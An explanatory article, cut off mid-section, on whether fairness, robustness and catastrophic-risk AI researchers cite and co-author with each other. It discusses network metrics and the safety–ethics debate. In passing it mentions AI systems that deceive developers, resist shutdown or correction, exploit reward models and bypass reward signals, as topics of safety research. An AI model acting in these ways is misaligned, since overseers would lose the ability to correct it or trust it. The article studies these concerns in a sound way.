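# Do fairness, robustness and catastrophic-risk researchers cite each other?

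## The three groups and how links between them are measured

Fairness research, robustness research and catastrophic-risk research all aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). People often call all three "AI safety", but the researchers started from different worries and often publish in different places. Every paper lists its authors and references, so we can partly measure how much the groups work together and read each other by drawing networks of who writes with whom and who cites whom.

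### Who the three groups are

Fairness researchers study unequal treatment. A typical question is whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on Black women than on white men. Their work is part of the wider field of AI ethics, which also covers privacy and accountability. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) traces that field to tests that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search systems already in use. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) name the field's main venues as two conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Both started in 2018.

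Most published counts cover AI ethics as a whole, which is much broader than fairness. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The models classified 4,226 as ethics papers, of which only 42% were about fairness and discrimination. About two thirds of them appeared at the large general conferences on machine learning and language processing, so downloading the proceedings of FAccT is not enough to find the fairness community.

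Robustness researchers want models to stay reliable when the input is unusual, changed or hostile. For example, a program that recognises stop signs should still recognise one with a sticker on it. An early landmark is the 2013 paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a citation study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the 2013 paper was among the ten works most cited by papers on trustworthy AI. The literature on such attacks began growing quickly around 2017. It appears mainly at the general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known), and also at SaTML, a small specialist meeting.

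Robustness research is also harder to define as a group than fairness research. Toney and Probasco sorted the scientific literature into clusters of papers that cite each other, and found AI papers using the word "robustness" in 8,758 clusters and AI papers using "fairness" in 958. Anyone who builds a model may report how robust it is without belonging to a community that studies robustness.

Catastrophic-risk researchers study very large harms. They ask, for instance, whether a capable AI system could deceive its developers and resist being shut down, or help a novice make a biological weapon. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin their history of the field with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in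 AI Safety*, then turned part of that worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One of them was robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it encounters in use. The agendas of robustness and catastrophic-risk research therefore overlapped early on.

The catastrophic-risk group has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to build part of their collection from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Conference proceedings contain little of the material outsiders associate with the field. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's collection, only 28 were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Any study that relies on proceedings alone will therefore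 undercount the group.

### What the label covers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two uses of the term "AI safety". On what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the concern is bias, unreliable models or human extinction. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They point out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety contains both, since it opens with a broad definition that covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and then gives special weight to existential risk.

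Most studies of the divide compare two groups, "safety" and "ethics", and have to decide where robustness belongs. Roytburg and Miller count it as safety, as do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. A few classifications keep it separate. Silva uses a separate class for reliability and explanation, and so does *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an online survey of 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If robustness counts as safety, work between a robustness researcher and a catastrophic-risk researcher falls within one group and isn't counted as a link between groups.

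### Four kinds of link

A fairness paper and a robustness paper are linked by *direct citation* if one cites the other. They are linked by *co-citation* if a later paper, such as a survey, cites both. They are linked by *bibliographic coupling* if both cite the same earlier work, such as the paper that introduced a dataset they both use. A *co-authorship network* instead links researchers who have written a paper together.

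Direct citation has the best record for mapping science. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, grouped papers by each of the three citation-based links and checked the groupings against articles with at least 100 references. They assumed that a good map would gather the references of such an article into few clusters, and direct citation did this best. This is good evidence about finding topics, but it does not settle which link best captures influence between groups.

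A count of direct citations treats every citation as contact between groups, because reference lists don't record why a paper was cited. A paper may cite another because it uses the method, because reviewers expect the citation, or because its authors think the other paper is wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read some 3,500 papers and score how seriously each engaged with the other side of the safety–ethics divide, and they checked samples of the scores by hand. In each field, more than four in five of the papers that referred to the other field did so without much engagement. Among ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5% rejected its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics.

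A lack of citations can also mislead, because two groups can use the same method without citing each other. Once a technique enters a software library or a textbook, people may use it without citing its source, or cite whoever made it popular. Researchers can also reinvent a tool that the neighbouring group already has. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of such rediscovery "without cross-citation or learning", but they did not count cases of it. To catch either case, somebody has to read the papers and trace the method itself.

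Co-citation and bibliographic coupling have weaknesses related to timing and popularity. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes that co-citation depends on later authors, so it leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet. This is a serious omission in AI, where a large share of the literature is only a year or two old. Co-citation is also sensitive to surveys, since one with 200 references creates 19,900 co-cited pairs, many of which have little to do with each other. Bibliographic coupling works from the day a paper appears, but two papers may share a reference only because everyone in machine learning cites it. Both measures can link papers whose authors did not know of each other's work.

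Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because they consider citations a noisy sign of reception and think that writing a paper together shows fuller engagement. Their reasoning seems sound, but co-authorship is also the most demanding of the four tests, since a fairness researcher may read robustness papers for years without writing one with a robustness researcher. Roytburg and Miller accept this and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. A few large projects can also dominate the count unless the analyst gives their links less weight, because a paper with two authors adds one link to the network, while a paper with thirty adds 435.

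Papers in separate clusters on a citation map may still cite each other often, because a clustering method puts each paper where its citation ties are densest, even if it has many ties elsewhere. Toney and Probasco picked out 18 citation-based clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used words such as "fairness", "privacy" or "robustness". Six of these concerned adversarial attacks, meaning inputs or data that someone has altered to make a model fail, and a separate one concerned algorithmic fairness. This separation doesn't show that the two literatures ignore each other. Toney and Probasco also plotted citations between the 18 clusters, and took the density of those connections as a sign that some clusters belonged together.

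### Observed against expected

Counting the citations that cross a boundary is the easy part. Whether the count is high or low depends on what one would expect, and an invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a collection of papers contains 10,000 citations, distributed like this:

| Citing papers | To fairness | To robustness | To catastrophic risk | Citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2,500 | 400 | 100 | 3,000 |
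| Robustness | 300 | 4,200 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Catastrophic risk | 200 | 400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Citations received | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Fairness papers receive 30% of all citations in the collection. If robustness papers cited them at that rate, 1,500 of their 5,000 citations would go to fairness papers. Only 300 do, which is 6%. The *observed-to-expected ratio* is 6% divided by 30%, or 0.2, so robustness papers cite fairness papers one fifth as often as expected. A ratio of 1 means citations are as frequent as expected, and a ratio above 1 means they are more frequent. The ratio can differ between the two directions. Fairness papers cite robustness papers 400 times, compared with an expected 1,500, which gives a ratio of about 0.27.

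A ratio of 0.2 does not by itself show that one group ignores another. Of the 3,000 citations that fairness papers receive, 2,500 come from other fairness papers. Every specialised field builds mostly on its own earlier work, and this alone puts the ratio for outsiders well below 1. Timing can also distort the ratio, because a robustness paper from 2015 could not have cited a fairness paper from 2018. A careful analyst therefore counts only the works that already existed when each citing paper was written.

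### Homophily and the assortativity coefficient

*Homophily* is the share of links between members of the same group. In the example, 2,500 + 4,200 + 1,400 = 8,100 of the 10,000 citations are within a group, so homophily is 81%.

That number depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. Suppose one group makes and receives 90% of the citations, another makes and receives the remaining 10%, and everybody cites at random. The same-group share would still be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A raw figure, such as the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller report for co-authorship, therefore means little without knowing the share expected by chance.

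*Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) reports that 87.1% of men's citations in computer science go to other men. Men are 83.8% of the group, so the excess over the baseline is about three percentage points. The p-value for that excess (the probability of a result this large by chance alone) still rounds to zero. With enough data, even a small preference is easy to detect, so a tiny p-value doesn't show how strong the preference is.

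The standard way to correct for group size is the assortativity coefficient, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines as

$$r = \frac{\text{observed same-group share} - \text{expected same-group share}}{1 - \text{expected same-group share}}$$

The expected share is each group's share of the citations made multiplied by its share of the citations received, summed over the three groups. In the invented example this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. The coefficient is then (0.81 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.69.

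A coefficient of 0 means that links within groups are as common as random mixing would produce, and 1 means that every link is within a group. Negative values mean that links within groups are rarer than that. The minimum, reached when every link is between groups, is usually above −1 (here it is about −0.61), because random mixing between several groups already produces many such links.

Newman's own example is race among heterosexual couples in a 1992 San Francisco survey. In about 74% of couples, both partners were from the same racial group, compared with about 31% expected by chance, giving an r of 0.62. The sorting is far stronger than among male computer scientists, even though their raw figure is higher, at 87%.

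The coefficient still depends on where the groups are drawn. Merging robustness and catastrophic risk in the table into one "safety" group, as the two-group studies do, raises the same-group share from 81% to 90% and r from 0.69 to 0.76, even though the citations themselves are unchanged. Both figures rise because the 900 citations between robustness and catastrophic-risk papers now count as same-group, which leaves only the sharper split between fairness and everything else.

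A single coefficient also averages over the whole network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates this with five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 links. All five have an overall coefficient of exactly 0, but their local patterns differ widely. Fairness and robustness researchers might cite each other freely on one topic and hardly at all on another, and the average would not show the difference.

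### Null models

The expected share in Newman's formula is calculated from group totals, so it doesn't show how far a real network, with a few very prolific authors and many occasional ones, might differ from that figure by chance. To estimate this, researchers compare the real network with many randomised versions of it, generated from a *null model*. Two kinds of null model are common.

In the first kind, the analyst keeps every link in place, randomly reassigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers, and recalculates homophily. Repeating this a thousand times shows the spread of values to expect when labels have nothing to do with links. If the real value is higher than nearly all of these, chance is a poor explanation for it.

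*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 5,348 computer science professors in the United States. Neither men nor women collaborated with their own gender more often than in the shuffled networks. Some earlier studies had found that men favour men as co-authors. Barnes and colleagues suggest that those studies may not have controlled properly for the structure of the network, though computer science may be different. The test was able to detect homophily, since it found strong homophily by race among the largest groups.

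The second kind leaves the labels in place and rewires the links. It cuts every link in the middle and joins the loose ends at random. Each researcher keeps the same number of links, so a professor with 200 collaborators still has 200, but to randomly chosen people. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, explain why keeping those numbers matters. Many properties of a network follow largely from how many links each node has, so almost any real network appears rich in structure compared with a random one that doesn't preserve those numbers.

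In 1938 Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners each, and compared the answers with seven random versions made by hand. An analyst can rewire a network in several ways and has to decide, for example, whether the random network may contain two links between the same pair of people, as real co-authorship data often do. In three case studies, Fosdick and colleagues reached substantially different conclusions by changing such settings.

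Both null models treat any two researchers as possible partners, whatever they work on, and this weakness matters a good deal for AI research. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows how it can mislead, using a constructed example of two small fields with four papers each. One field has mostly male authors and the other has many more women. Within each field, men and women write together slightly more often than they would if paired at random. Pooling the eight papers raises the measure of homophily to 0.45, only because people write with colleagues in their own field.

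Wang and colleagues correct for this with a null model that shuffles authors almost entirely within narrow specialisms. For 252,413 papers from the JSTOR archive, the model gave an expected homophily of 0.05, compared with an observed 0.11. The make-up of fields and teams therefore accounted for nearly half of the apparent preference for co-authors of the same gender, and Wang and colleagues attribute only the rest to behaviour.

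That remedy does not work well for fairness, robustness and catastrophic-risk research, because each group is itself a specialism. Shuffling authors only within their own topic would hide the separation under study. The usual null models can show that the groups are further apart than expected by chance, but not whether their researchers avoid each other or work on different problems. A better baseline would be other pairs of machine-learning specialisms of similar size, such as speech recognition and computer vision, which are not generally described as being at odds.

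## Three views of how the groups relate

Researchers were arguing about how separate these groups are well before anyone measured it. Some think safety and ethics researchers have split into two camps and that the split does damage. Others think AI safety is one continuous field that looks divided because of a few loud debates. Still others think the separation is reasonable, either because different problems need different specialists or because the two sides have a political disagreement that nobody should play down.

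Most of this argument is between catastrophic-risk researchers and people in AI ethics. Robustness researchers rarely take part as a separate group, although this largely depends on how one classifies them.

### A harmful divide

Roytburg and Miller expect market pressure to favour capability over caution, because a company usually earns more from what its model can do than from holding the model back. In their view, the two communities that worry about harm both want more work on "alignment" (roughly, making AI systems act in line with human values) but mean different things by it, even though this market pressure should make them natural allies. Safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, because developers may give a system the wrong objective. Ethics researchers ask whose values the objective represents, which makes alignment a problem of justice.

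Each side also has a standing complaint about the other. Ethics researchers say that work on unlikely but extreme risks takes money, talent and attention from harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalised people, who are in effect told to wait. Safety researchers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller don't decide who is right, but they think these complaints help explain why the groups rarely write papers together. They also think each programme depends on the other, because a system has to be just to be truly safe, and people can't rely on it to be just unless they can control it.

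The best-known public clash came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce AI's harm to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already causing. Roytburg and Miller, however, count support for the pause as a sign of common ground. Both readings are possible because people can agree that companies should slow down but disagree about why.

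Roytburg and Miller's most serious charge is that each community "exports an incomplete vision" of alignment to policymakers. They say the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias. Their other example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which discusses fairness at length but offers few technical means of achieving it and doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe.

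The *International AI Safety Report* is a poor example of a one-sided document. As Silva notes, it groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it discusses bias under malfunctions. Its many contributors include Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Hoda Heidari, both known for work on accountability and fairness. UNESCO's recommendation is a better example, but UNESCO set out to write about ethics. To show that a rift between researchers made a document one-sided, somebody would have to trace how the advice reached its drafters.

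Roytburg and Miller propose three remedies:

- **Shared tests.** One benchmark could require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it break its rules) and also to treat different groups of people equally.
- **Shared venues.** Conferences could run joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.
- **Shared methods.** Safety researchers have developed ways of working out what happens inside a neural network, and auditors could use these to look for bias. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in designing a system. That could help safety researchers who want AI systems to follow human values and need to find out what those values are.

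The proposal on methods makes most sense if few methods cross between the groups already.

### One continuous field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests. They see three drawbacks in tying it to existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The framing may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. It may lead the public to think the field is only about extinction. And people who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general, including some they would have accepted on other grounds.

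To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus. They looked for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", together with terms for some stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. They also followed citation links from eleven influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers this produced, they kept 383, after removing those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or were useful only in one narrow application.

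Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk they address and found eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when an image classifier learns from mislabelled pictures or fails on corrupted ones. The second was a lack of monitoring, which includes models too opaque to check, and the third was mistakes in specifying what a system should do. The next four were weak control over an agent's goals, learning agents that try dangerous actions, adversarial attacks, and data that change over time. The smallest type, undesirable behaviour, covers agents that rewrite their own code, bypass their reward signal or resist correction. It also includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

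Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Aircraft and nuclear engineers also worry about reliability, and the mathematical methods that some researchers use to verify AI systems were first used on conventional software and hardware. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to keep existential risk as a topic but stop viewing everything else in terms of it.

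The review's result depends partly on its search terms. A search for "robust" will find many robustness papers, and one without "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination" will miss much of the fairness literature. The review also leaves out the online forums where catastrophic-risk researchers hold much of their discussion, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and it stops at 1 November 2023. So we can't use it to estimate what share of all safety work concerns present systems. It does establish that a sizeable peer-reviewed literature addresses present failures for stated reasons of safety, which means the field does not consist only of speculation about superintelligence. But papers grouped under the same heading may be by researchers who have never read each other's work.

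A more technical argument for continuity comes from Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (ML is machine learning). They set out four problems:

| Problem | Aim |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and rare events |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, unreliable predictions and hidden abilities |
| Alignment | Give systems goals that reflect human values, and make them pursue those goals safely |
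| External safety | Reduce dangers around the system, for instance by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks |

They present these as layers of protection, each of which catches some of what the others miss.

The link between robustness and catastrophic risk is clearest in their discussion of learned objectives. Human values are hard to write down as a formula, so developers may train one neural network to score behaviour and a second to earn high scores. Training then rewards the second network for exploiting mistakes in the first, much as an attacker looks for an altered image that fools a classifier. If the scoring network is easy to fool, a capable system may learn to get high scores without doing what anyone wanted. Research on adversarial images is therefore relevant to whether powerful systems pursue the right goals, though it looks remote from any catastrophe. Similarly,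 a monitor that flags unusual inputs in a hospital could help detect deception or misuse.

This is a stronger case than a shared vocabulary, because it rests on a technical problem that both groups have to solve, but it applies less to fairness. Hendrycks and colleagues include fairness among the values that a system might learn. They also "strongly support" fairness research, but list it, with privacy, ethics and policy, as a related area outside the scope of their agenda. The evidence for one continuous field therefore mostly connects robustness with catastrophic-risk research, and there could still be a real gap between those two and fairness.

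### The near-term/long-term split

Attempts to join the camps go back further. In the late 2010s people usually described them as "near-term" (privacy, biased algorithms) and "long-term" (very advanced AI). Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens later, so people worried about the long term had reason to follow them. People working on present problems could in turn use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

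*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) went further and argued that the labels themselves caused problems because they conflated four separate choices, each a matter of degree. Researchers choose whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), immediate effects or distant ones (impacts), and well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty). They also choose whether to concentrate on the very largest harms or consider harms of every size (extremity).

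The benefit of separating them is clearest for a topic that fits neither camp. For example, algorithms already in use might deepen inequality in a way that later generations can't reverse, which would be a long-term and possibly extreme effect of current technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting such questions, and placed most of their own work in this area.

They also give an example of how the labels lead people to argue about different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

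Better labels would not remove every disagreement, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't claim they would. Someone who thinks we should help the worst-off first has a reason to work on fairness whatever they believe about the pace of AI progress, while someone who gives future people the same weight as the living may choose other work on the same evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state such assumptions, hoping this will reduce hostility and reveal chances to collaborate.

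The policy paper *Bridging the gap* proposes a more limited form of cooperation. It borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. For example, two groups could both support compulsory audits of AI systems, one because it fears discrimination and the other because it fears loss of control. Groups that cooperate this way might hardly cite each other.

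### Separation as a division of labour

The groups may be separate because, like most specialists, they need different knowledge for their work. Someone who studies how benefit claimants can appeal against an automated decision needs to know about law and institutions, and probably needs to talk to claimants. Research on whether an AI agent could tamper with its own reward signal requires knowledge of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Neither researcher has an obvious reason to read the other's papers every week. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the history of AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering, which were separate disciplines long before AI systems were in wide use.

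In their later study of the divide, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list several advantages of separation, although they favour more cooperation. Independent groups can follow different lines of inquiry without "a forced synthesis" diluting either. Researchers can avoid divisive debates about values, get on with concrete work and keep their funding out of political disputes. Groups with different aims can still form a coalition and speak to regulators together.

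The drawback is that problems on the border between two fields may go unstudied. For example, when a hospital starts to admit different patients, a medical model may keep its average accuracy but make more of its errors on one group of them. This is both a robustness problem and a fairness problem, and a researcher who checks only the average will miss it. Researchers may also reinvent each other's tools, though this is a smaller drawback if useful methods reach the neighbouring field by some other route.

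Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for connecting only the problems that the communities share. They accept that connecting the communities themselves, or their moral and political outlooks, may be neither possible nor desirable. In doing so, they concede a good deal to the defenders of specialisation. On this view, low co-authorship isn't automatically a failure.

### Separation as a political disagreement

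Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), thinks the dispute is about power. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) accused the movement of driving the AI research agenda and setting off a race to spread harmful systems.

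Gebru and Torres develop the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Émile Torres is a philosopher and former member of the longtermist movement, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Their argument has an engineering part and a historical part.

The engineering part concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. Testers of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays can list the conditions it will meet and measure its errors. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI this way, because nobody can say what it is for. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, which engineers can make safe. Bender and Hanna made the same point on their podcast in December 2025, calling AGI "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal", a phrase they credit to Gebru, Margaret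 Mitchell and others.

Gebru and Torres use history to try to explain why people pursue AGI anyway. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle. Transhumanism is the project of radically enhancing human beings through technology, and Torres says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

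On this account, people who fear that AGI will kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible hold closely related views. Torres says that they disagree about the probability of disaster but share a picture of the future in which digital minds spread through space. Gebru adds that an AI researcher could once easily avoid such people, but that they are now prominent in the field's funding, and says "they're actually preventing me from doing my job". If that is right, joint workshops would not help, because they would lend credibility to the project Gebru wants to stop.

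Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote a 2021 critique of large language models with Gebru and others, rejects the word "schism". In a 2023 blog post that the news site OODA Loop excerpted, she calls this framing ahistorical. The word implies that one group split, and Bender doesn't think the people warning of rogue AI and the people documenting present harm were ever one group.

Catastrophic-risk researchers accept much of the engineering argument. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that testing a model on particular cases gives only limited evidence that it is safe, and that large models develop abilities their designers did not foresee. They conclude that the world needs new safety methods soon, whereas Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should build such systems. The two sides disagree about whether stopping is possible or worthwhile. Testers can also ask narrower questions about a general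 system, such as whether it helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but a good answer to one of these doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

The historical part is harder to use as a guide to research. A test for deception works or fails regardless of who paid for it, although funders influence which tests exist. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything at all. It covers both people who want to halt AI research and people who want to speed it up, a difference that matters to regulators. In the blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a safety researcher jokes that ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, accelerationists mistake them for ethicists, and the safety people want to be friends with both.

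Gebru and Torres criticise the movement to build AGI and the safety work attached to it. A robustness researcher who makes tumour detection more reliable is doing the kind of work they recommend. Their argument therefore gives fairness researchers a reason to avoid some catastrophic-risk researchers, but not to avoid robustness research.

### Where the evidence could decide

**Do the groups mix less than specialisation alone would predict?** If fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers are merely specialists, they should mix about as much as researchers in other comparable pairs of fields. If Roytburg and Miller are right, they should mix less than that. Gebru and Torres would expect the same, so a large gap wouldn't show which pair is right, because their disagreement is about whether anyone should close it. If safety is one continuous field, at least robustness and catastrophic-risk researchers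 should mix freely.

The studies may not have counted the right people. Silva puts reliability in its own category because both safety and ethics researchers claim such work, and because ordinary gains in reliability would otherwise count as safety research. If most of the "safety" authors in a study are robustness researchers, their distance from ethics is weak evidence about the dispute over AGI. The study could also miss any contact between catastrophic-risk and fairness researchers.

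A division of labour can work well if the groups use each other's finished tools, even if their researchers never meet. If each group keeps rebuilding tools that another already has, or never hears of them, there is a much stronger case for deliberately connecting the groups. Citations can only partly show whether methods pass between groups, and co-authorship can't show it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect a broad idea of "AI safety" to bring more people into the field. Gebru and Torres think that the language of safety already protects companies from scrutiny, and a broader label could protect them further. Researchers may also pick up a useful method whatever its field is called. If so, the name matters for funding and policy but has little effect on the exchange of ideas.

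## Who writes papers together

If safety and ethics researchers have split into two camps, they should rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller tested this on the proceedings of twelve conferences and found that more than four in five collaborations were within one camp. Their data show a clear separation, though probably a weaker one than that figure suggests. Their tables give much less support to their claims that the connection between the camps is fragile and that the two are unusually far apart.

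### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers that the twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. The 2025 volumes of NeurIPS and ICML had not yet come out. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three are specialist meetings (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice.

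They then drew up two lists of keywords by hand, using surveys of each field. The safety list has 114 entries, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution". The ethics list has 102, such as "disparate impact", "predictive policing" and "hate speech". They excluded any paper that matched neither list. On a test set of 225 papers whose field they already knew, the lists identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-alarm rates were high, at 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

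To remove the false alarms, Roytburg and Miller had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decide whether its main topic was safety, ethics or neither. Two people checked 120 of these decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. This second filter cut the collection to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They went back to the keywords for the labels, though. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number of keywords it matches from both lists. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An author's score pools the matches from all their papers. This is a strange choice, because the model had already assigned each paper to a field, and the keywords had proved unreliable enough to need a second filter. Some of the keywords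 are also very general. "Validation" and "testing" are on the safety list, so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results could end up as mixed.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 (18.3%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

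The last step removed everyone with only one paper in the collection, 78% of all authors, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Subtracting the bottom row of the table from the one above shows that only 9% of the 16,126 people removed were mixed, compared with 51% of those who stayed. An author becomes mixed by matching one keyword from each list, and every additional paper is another chance to do so. The label therefore partly reflects how much someone has published.

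### How strong the separation is

In Roytburg and Miller's author network, 83.1% of links joined two authors on the same side (homophily). Of the links involving at least one safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

Both of these figures are lower than the overall figure because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups' figures, but only once in the overall total.

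With only two labels, the three percentages are enough to work out how the links divide:

| Type of link | Share of all links |
|---|---|
| Safety–safety | about 47% |
| Ethics–ethics | about 36% |
| Safety–ethics | about 17% |

Roytburg and Miller don't report these shares, which are calculated from the published percentages. The shares imply that safety authors make up about 55% of the ends of co-authorship links and ethics authors about 45%. If people chose co-authors regardless of group, the same-group share would be 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 51%. Newman's assortativity coefficient, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation, is then (0.83 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.66 using unrounded inputs.

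The figure for safety and ethics authors is high, slightly above the 0.62 for race among San Francisco couples. Newman also calculated 0.59 for the 2000 season of American college football, where links are games and groups are regional conferences whose members mostly play each other. Taken at face value, safety and ethics authors keep to their own side slightly more than college football teams keep to their own conference.

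The coefficient can mislead when one group is much larger than the other or when the groups differ in how readily they mix, as Karimi and Oliveira (2022) show in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*. The groups here are split 55 to 45, so unequal size is not much of a problem, but it would be a serious one in a comparison of fairness researchers with the few catastrophic-risk researchers who publish at these conferences.

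Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers with a shared author. Its homophily is 71.2%, which they describe as "slightly less pronounced". But the same calculation gives a coefficient of only about 0.40, so the difference is substantial. Only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper.

The paper network may be more informative than the author network, because a link between a safety paper and an ethics paper means that at least one person worked on both. About 29% of the paper network's links are of this kind. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few "bridge" authors, who make the literature look more connected than the people are. One person with ten papers on each side would create 100 such links. Another possible explanation is that many ordinary researchers move between topics, which doesn't show in the author network because each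 person has a single label there.

### What happened to the mixed authors

The calculation above assumes two labels, but just over half of the retained authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled the mixed authors, though their numbers rule out some possibilities.

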